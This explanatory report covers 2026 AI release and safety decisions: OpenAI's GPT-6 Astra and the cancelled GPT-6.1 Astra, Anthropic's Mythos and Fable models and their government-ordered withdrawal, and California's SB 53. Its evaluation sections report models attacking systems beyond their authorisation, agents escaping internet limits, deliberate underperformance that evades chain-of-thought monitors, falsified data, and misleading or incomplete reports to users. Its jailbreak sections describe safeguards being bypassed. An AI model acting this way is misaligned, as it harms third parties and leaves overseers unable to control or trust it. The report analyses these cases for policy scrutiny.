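The public release began on 3 September. It went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, OpenAI's programme for vetted cybersecurity users, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Most paying customers and API developers were to follow within days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that people on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan would not get access.

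OpenAI was more cautious about expanding Astra's permitted uses than about expanding access to it. At launch, Astra would review code and repair flaws, but it would refuse to write demonstration attacks, which prove that a flaw can be exploited. Defenders need these demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so OpenAI planned a less restrictive configuration, Daybreak Blue, for the following weeks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration attacks in its default configuration and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

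The restriction on users did less. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised wider access "over the coming days" and named no result from the first stage that could prevent it. A few days of use by selected security organisations was also unlikely to reveal a rare failure among ordinary customers.

For problems after launch, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause or end a conversation when it detects serious unauthorised action by the model. This is deployment correction on the smallest scale, because it can stop one agent while the service continues for everyone else. OpenAI discloses that the monitor runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and that on some API requests it can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

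### The refusal and honeypot results

To support its claim of stronger safeguards, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The requests were jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. Attacker models had written them to beat earlier GPT models, so Sol was almost certain to do badly. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so the test measured more than Astra's memory of that data.

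So the 32-point gap probably exaggerates how much safer Astra is in ordinary use. On another test, using cyber conversations from the live service, Astra scored slightly worse than Sol (0.970 against 0.983, where 1 is safe). It scored better in the more realistic of two sets of agent tasks.

Even at 91.5%, roughly one jailbreak in twelve succeeds. Real attempts are not independent, but if they were, an attacker with ten prompts of this quality would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting at least one through. OpenAI ran this test without the filters that protect the live service. Four private companies attacked the model with those filters on and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find some new jailbreaks, which it then worked to block.

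The second comparison concerns the model's own conduct. OpenAI built a honeypot test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden code as proof. It hid a second code in the systems around the test, which the model had no permission to enter. A model stuck on its task could cheat by attacking those systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been working on difficult problems from the same benchmark.

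Astra made no such attempt. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI tested without production safeguards, varies between its publications:

| Where OpenAI reports the result | What it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| *Path to Astra*, 1 September | Attempts to access the planted targets | 56% |
| Launch announcement, 3 September | Going beyond the authorised target | 48.2% |
| System card, 3 September | Substantial attacks, at maximum reasoning effort | 55.4% |
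| System card, updated test, 22 September | Attempts, at maximum reasoning effort | 59.6% |
| System card, updated test, 22 September | Successful attacks, at maximum reasoning effort | 53.0% |

The launch announcement doesn't explain its lower number. A note there says all scores are the maximum at any reasoning effort, but the system card reports a higher rate at maximum effort, so the note can't be right if both used the same data. OpenAI may have meant each model's best score, which here would be the lowest, or it may have used a different run or a narrower definition of an attack. The updated test suggests that the definition matters, since counting only successful attacks lowers Sol's rate by 6.6 percentage points. By either figure, the older model attacked the honeypot in about half the tests, while Astra attacked it in none.

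OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots of this kind, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It also cautions that the test had only two planted targets and cannot show how Astra would behave elsewhere.

### The UK institute's results and the fall in monitorability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a situation in which Astra did go out of bounds, and the system card includes its results. AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

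The attacks were simulated, and Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. The result is less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation. But earlier models from another company wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. AISI also found that Astra often asked for permission, then sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated replies. A developer relying only on the honeypot score would have missed all of this.

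The same system card reports a substantial fall in monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. Models such as Astra write out a "chain of thought" before they answer or act, and OpenAI's monitors read it together with the model's actions. The chain of thought helps most with misconduct that looks innocent from the actions alone. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test produces the same wrong answers as one that lacks the ability.

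In one experiment, OpenAI told each model to do badly on purpose and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would "likely be unable to catch it reliably" if Astra covertly underperformed. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better when misconduct was blatant, and caught every successful attack on the honeypot.

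AISI's measurements suggest the same. Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that the 31-minute estimate might be too high, for instance if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. AISI did not directly test whether Astra could evade monitors, and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

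OpenAI argued that it could still release Astra because the evasion appeared mainly when testers asked for it, and because Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol. Its largest piece of evidence was a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

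However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation by having a monitor judge the model's chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the fall in flags could be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Astra also did better in tests that graded visible outcomes, such as whether it made an unauthorised transaction. Still, OpenAI cannot treat the alignment results as fully independent reassurance about the loss of monitorability.

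The outside evaluator Apollo Research was also cautious. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, against 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the second-highest reasoning setting in Apollo's results, Astra showed in 41.1% of samples that it knew it was being tested. Apollo had only three days with the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The forum post *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* rejects any general claim about alignment based on counts from routine tasks. That is a fair objection to the launch announcement, which described Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", but it is too strong for a release decision, which has to use some measurement.

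OpenAI promised not to accept a further fall in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users.

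According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without checking with them, and used outside tools when that could be risky. The Journal reported more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian article based on a Reuters report.

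The new version also had advantages. It wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own, and was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. An agent that stops at every obstacle is of little use, but one that keeps trying every way round will eventually try something its user never allowed.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of a working gate than GPT-6 Astra's delay. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but its own researchers found the faults and customers never received it. The company had promised in 2025 to let behaviour problems such as deception block a launch, and here it did. Jain didn't say in the statement whether the decision was based on that promise, the Preparedness Framework or some other rule.

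The circumstances made the decision easier, though. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a leading product to sell. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and its executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Beaumont reports these events for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. A careless launch that week would have been embarrassing. But OpenAI's annual developer conference was also the next day, and cancelling an upgrade just before such an event has a commercial cost. Public pressure may have strengthened OpenAI's resolve, but it doesn't explain why the company held back this particular model.

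OpenAI attributed the September training pause to a separate incident, in which an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a vague condition that only OpenAI could judge. Bloomberg (2026) reported that by 17 November OpenAI had resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. The length of the pause is uncertain, because Bloomberg described it as brief but also said that training had only recently resumed.

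### What GPT-6.2 Astra had to pass

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on the planned October date. OpenAI had hoped to reuse the cancelled model's base for later GPT-6 models, so it may not have had to start again.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it named the areas where the model had failed but gave no test scores or pass marks. The safety overview in GPT-6.2 Astra's system card compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra. These disclosures therefore don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed. OpenAI may well have compared the two models on those tests internally. Publishing the results would have been the simplest way to show that it had fixed the faults, and would not have required revealing anything useful to attackers.

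In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have treated the models differently because GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse, or because leaving out an obstacle is less serious than misdescribing work. It could also have lowered its standard. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without the cancelled model's results.

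OpenAI also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, and adjusted what they would refuse in response. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitorability had therefore fallen again only ten weeks after OpenAI promised to respect a limit, and outsiders cannot tell how close the new model came to that limit. OpenAI had listed several lines of research in September, but they had not reversed the trend by November. thezvi sees no sign of a plan to fix the problem, which is a little unfair given the research OpenAI listed.

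GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement. The 2025 framework requires only stronger security controls at that level, so the rating alone did not prevent release. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, leads with better performance and lower prices.

### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro

A gate can also fail because a model is not required to pass it. Critics point to two earlier releases, although neither involved OpenAI releasing a model it had found unsafe.

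OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate card. When the model reached ChatGPT the following month, Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already released.

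This reply is reasonable for severe harm, because a weaker model is unlikely to cross a new capability threshold if a more capable one has already passed. The second version of the framework, dated the day after GPT-4.1's release, takes a similar approach. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability. The reply is weaker on other kinds of harm, because a less capable model can still be more deceptive or easier to jailbreak. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew later that April showed that a lot can go wrong without any new dangerous ability.

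GPT-5.4 Pro, from 2026, is harder to exempt on those grounds. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the card doesn't cover Pro, and OpenAI published no separate safety evaluations for Pro. It may have run tests that it didn't publish. OpenAI's Pro versions use more computing power on each question to get better results than the standard version.

The framework covers a new release only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses, so OpenAI could argue that its safeguards for GPT-5.4 Thinking were already enough for Pro. But the framework also calls for evaluations at the "highest-capability tier of system settings". Results for a standard version cannot simply be assumed to hold at a higher setting, because extra computing power can affect behaviour as well as ability. When Apollo raised GPT-6 Astra's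 reasoning effort to the maximum, the share of samples that showed awareness of testing rose from 41.1% to 50.6%.

The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model. Under the framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" but does not have to announce that it has exempted a release. A customer who finds no safety evaluation for a model therefore cannot tell whether the group exempted it or never considered it.

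## Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models: restricted release and a government-ordered withdrawal

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, restricted its most capable model of spring 2026 to organisations it had chosen. In June it put a successor on general release with extra safeguards, but three days later the US government forced it to withdraw that model. Customers got it back on 1 July. Anthropic chose the restriction itself and objected to the withdrawal, so it is easier to tell who changed what than in OpenAI's cases.

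### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

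Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

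This was an approved list, one of the limits on users that O'Brien and colleagues describe. The partners received the hacking ability itself, so the restriction worked only if Anthropic chose them well and they guarded their access. Before releasing the model more widely, Anthropic said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these first on a less dangerous Opus model, which is sensible because a faulty safeguard does less damage on a weaker model. But Anthropic did not say in the announcement what test result would show that the safeguards were good enough.

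Most of the evidence for the restriction came from Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Attackers need working exploits, so the jump supports the decision to keep the model from the general public. The review gives less support to the claim that Mythos transformed defence. Partners found ten thousand flaws with Mythos, but nobody has published how many they would have found with an older model and the same effort.

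A seven-month lead also roughly indicates how much time the restriction could provide before other developers caught up. Less than five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking.

### Fable 5 and the fallback to a weaker model

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards.

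Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards against hacking. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which is a separate AI model, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the exchange. Other new classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work that would speed up the development of competing AI models.

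The response to a blocked request depends on how the customer reaches the model. Anthropic's own apps send the request to the latest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time, and show the user which model answered. The main API by default returns a refusal with a reason. Developers who want a fallback there must build one or switch on Anthropic's. If a company overlooked this, its product could return an error where the Claude app would have given a weaker answer.

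Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger than in any earlier launch. A student's debugging question might therefore go to Opus because it resembles a search for security flaws. The company told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable, so at most one session in 20 involved a fallback. A security engineer or a biologist will trigger the classifiers far more often than someone drafting letters.

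The benefit is visible in ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 progress markers per attempt, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. With Fable's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic concluded that Fable gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. The result supports that conclusion for long attacks, but it is weaker evidence for short tasks, which may finish before the classifiers react.

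No written threshold required these safeguards. Anthropic's compliance framework has two risk tiers for hacking, and the company placed Mythos 5 in the lower one, for models that still depend on human input in large operations. It added the extra blocks because it was worried about the model's scores. Its better-known safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, didn't require them either. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the February 2026 rewrite removed all references to cyber operations. Six weeks later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its cyber risk. The company deserves credit for being more cautious than its rules required, but customers and regulators can't count on voluntary caution.

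### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

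The Commerce Department acted under export controls, which let the government require a licence before sensitive goods or technology go abroad. These rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The order applied this legal theory, written for blueprints and machine parts, to every foreign user of the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the term "deemed exports" when he withdrew the order, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

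The order would have let Americans keep using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) had reported the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the letter arrived. A developer can apply a narrow correction only if it knows which users the correction covers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality.

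Fable customers lost the model for almost three weeks. All other Claude models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which already handled Fable's blocked requests. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it yet. The same order six months later would have broken many more products. The order was meant to protect national security, but it also took away the newest tool that defenders in Project Glasswing had for finding flaws.

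The government had acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had prompted Fable past its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays this down. When the company repeated the work with weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

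Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models it used, and Amazon and the government both reviewed the evidence with Anthropic. If the comparison holds, the withdrawal kept almost nothing from attackers. Officials could still reasonably have wanted a pause, because they knew of one bypass, discovered within three days of launch, and could not know how much further it would go. That would justify a few days of urgent testing and a letter explaining the problem. It is harder to see why it justified 18 days of controls when, by Anthropic's account, the known bypass exposed only routine defensive work.

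Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if every narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no developer could release a new model. That warning is fair, because jailbreak resistance is a matter of degree.

### What changed before the models returned

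The government approved a partial return on 26 June, and a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

Nobody published a condition that Anthropic had to meet. Lutnick's post cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they reach people who shouldn't have them, but named no test. During those weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging,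 so users got back a slightly more restrictive product, even though weaker models would do what the classifier is meant to block.

Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
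- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for all leading developers.

The dispute exposed a gap, since neither side had an agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks that unlock only harmless tasks inside the safety margin, narrow ones that unlock a particular harmful task, and universal ones that open up a whole class of them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a scoring system based on four criteria:

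| Criterion | A high score means |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts much more than existing tools do |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works at the first or second attempt, with little skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. The draft could become a useful incident threshold, but the June outline sets no score at which a developer should withdraw a model. It provides for immediate countermeasures only in the most severe class, such as when attackers are already using a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banks. It would have given an official little guidance on whether to stop Fable on 12 June.

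Fable's withdrawal has the clearest cause of the corrections so far. Anthropic had no plan to withdraw the model and said publicly that it disagreed with the order, but it switched Fable off within hours because the law required it. The order changed deployment a great deal, but there is little evidence that it made anyone safer.

Anthropic also made its selection of users more formal after the summer. On 6 October, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply to use its models with fewer blocks. The program has three levels of access, and Project Glasswing's members moved into one of them.

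### A voluntary framework or a licence?

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to Just Security, the order's two main provisions set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can work together on software flaws, and call for a "voluntary framework" under which developers share their most advanced models with the government for review. Officials would get access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

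The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. Just Security adds that it could hardly have done so, because the order invokes no statutory basis for a licensing scheme and courts would quickly block a scheme without one. Export controls already had a statutory basis, which may explain why the administration used them against Fable.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration pressured OpenAI to do this, and Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) also describes a government request. The limit was temporary, and by August GPT-5.6 Sol was running in ChatGPT. The staged release resembled Glasswing, except that the government helped decide who got access first.

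Critics with different politics concluded that the framework was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary preapproval system, and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion, as does Lawfare's article. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it.

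OpenAI received a request, which a company can refuse, and the order's text gives a developer a strong argument in court if an official ever treats the framework as compulsory. But OpenAI got its request while Fable was still offline, and any company in that position would have noticed what the government could do to a model it disliked. Fable itself was subject to an actual licence requirement. Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign users from 12 to 30 June, and Lutnick's post explicitly ended that requirement.

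I hesitate to call this "licensing" because an ordinary licence, such as a driving licence, comes with a published test. Axios' *AI+ Government* described federal policy in June as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and the Brennan Center (2026) called the Fable ban chaotic. Under such a system, a developer can't test its model against the standard beforehand. It can only keep on good terms with officials, which rewards lobbying at least as much as safety.

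### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

Governments have less need to intervene if companies stop themselves. Anthropic once seemed to promise that it would, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

The policy required Anthropic to adopt stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), when its models reached certain levels of ability. ASL-3, for example, includes stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The first version, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment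 not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

A footnote allowed an exception to this. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could do so if a competitor had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

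Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause:

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause. Regular Risk Reports explain the danger and why Anthropic is going ahead |
| Protection of weights against theft by states | Required at higher levels of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
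| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Response to competitors | Start with strong safeguards, and lower them if competitors don't match them | Start with weaker ones, and strengthen them if competitors do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead |

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company can do that, and the old policy mattered because it appeared to require Anthropic to pause in some circumstances.

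Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models had been released by the time it ended. Governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped. No single company could provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, including a standard of security against the most capable states that the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible".

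The main argument was that if Anthropic paused while competitors carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also thought the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs.

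Many people who had followed the policy closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and think an honest policy is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. But they argue that the old promise discouraged reckless releases, since breaking it would have caused a scandal, while admitting to an unacceptable risk in a Risk Report will not. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic still assesses its own work. Outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the model is very capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Version 3.2 later let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight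 body, request a review in other cases.

The competition argument is serious, but Mythos Preview counts somewhat against it. Less than two months after arguing publicly that one company's restraint achieves little, Anthropic kept its best model off the open market on its own, and it did not fall behind. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic could still use Mythos Preview internally and sell it to partners, whereas a pause in training would have been a much bigger sacrifice. Still, the restricted release shows that a company has options between pausing everything and matching its least careful rival, and version 3.0 could have committed Anthropic to some of them. Williams and Freund suggest a modest one, requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

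Anthropic says that it developed its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons to meet the ASL-3 standard, and it modelled Fable's hacking safeguards on that work. So a requirement in the old policy, written in 2023, helped produce the technique that let Anthropic release Fable.

### Thresholds that moved as models approached them

Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The version history (Anthropic, 2026) shows that several revisions came shortly before or after a decision that depended on the policy's wording.

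On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It activated ASL-3 the same month. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If the model had reached that threshold, the company would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and voluntarily published a report on sabotage risk. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, which is reached when AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress.

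Anthropic's most telling revision was to its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which it changed on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable and Mythos 5. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the rare world-class specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

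One reason for the hesitation is an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. This is the kind of result one would expect if the model can stand in for specialists, but six teams are too few to prove this, and designing a defence isn't the same as building a weapon.

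Anthropic had already rewritten this threshold once. Under the March 2025 version, a model needed protections beyond ASL-3 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that with a separate threshold for novel weapons, which a model crossed if it could significantly help threat actors. Anthropic changed this wording in May. Two weeks later, its system card said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds close to the old wording. Anthropic may have good scientific reasons for the change, and it publishes marked-up copies so that anyone can compare the texts. It could answer the suspicion more directly by assessing each new model under both the old and new wording.

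For Fable's users, a different verdict might have changed little. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic responds when a model crosses the threshold by extending ASL-3-level protections to more kinds of biological work, and it had already added classifiers of that sort to Fable. The verdict matters more for the security of the weights. Anthropic concedes in the system card that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting at the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, though it doesn't think such states are making this a priority. Version 3.0 changed security strong enough to resist them from a requirement to a recommendation. Once a state had a copy of the weights, neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could withdraw it.

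## California's incident-reporting law and the AI agent break-ins of 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) largely lets AI developers write and revise their own safety policies. But since 1 January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. It also requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state. In summer 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and a California official said that the best-known break-in wasn't serious enough to report.

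The law, SB 53, was a compromise. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down. A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch".

### Who must report, and how quickly

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which applies to "frontier developers". A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Running at full speed, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 12 days to reach this threshold. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates,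 also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

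A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but this penalty doesn't apply to them.

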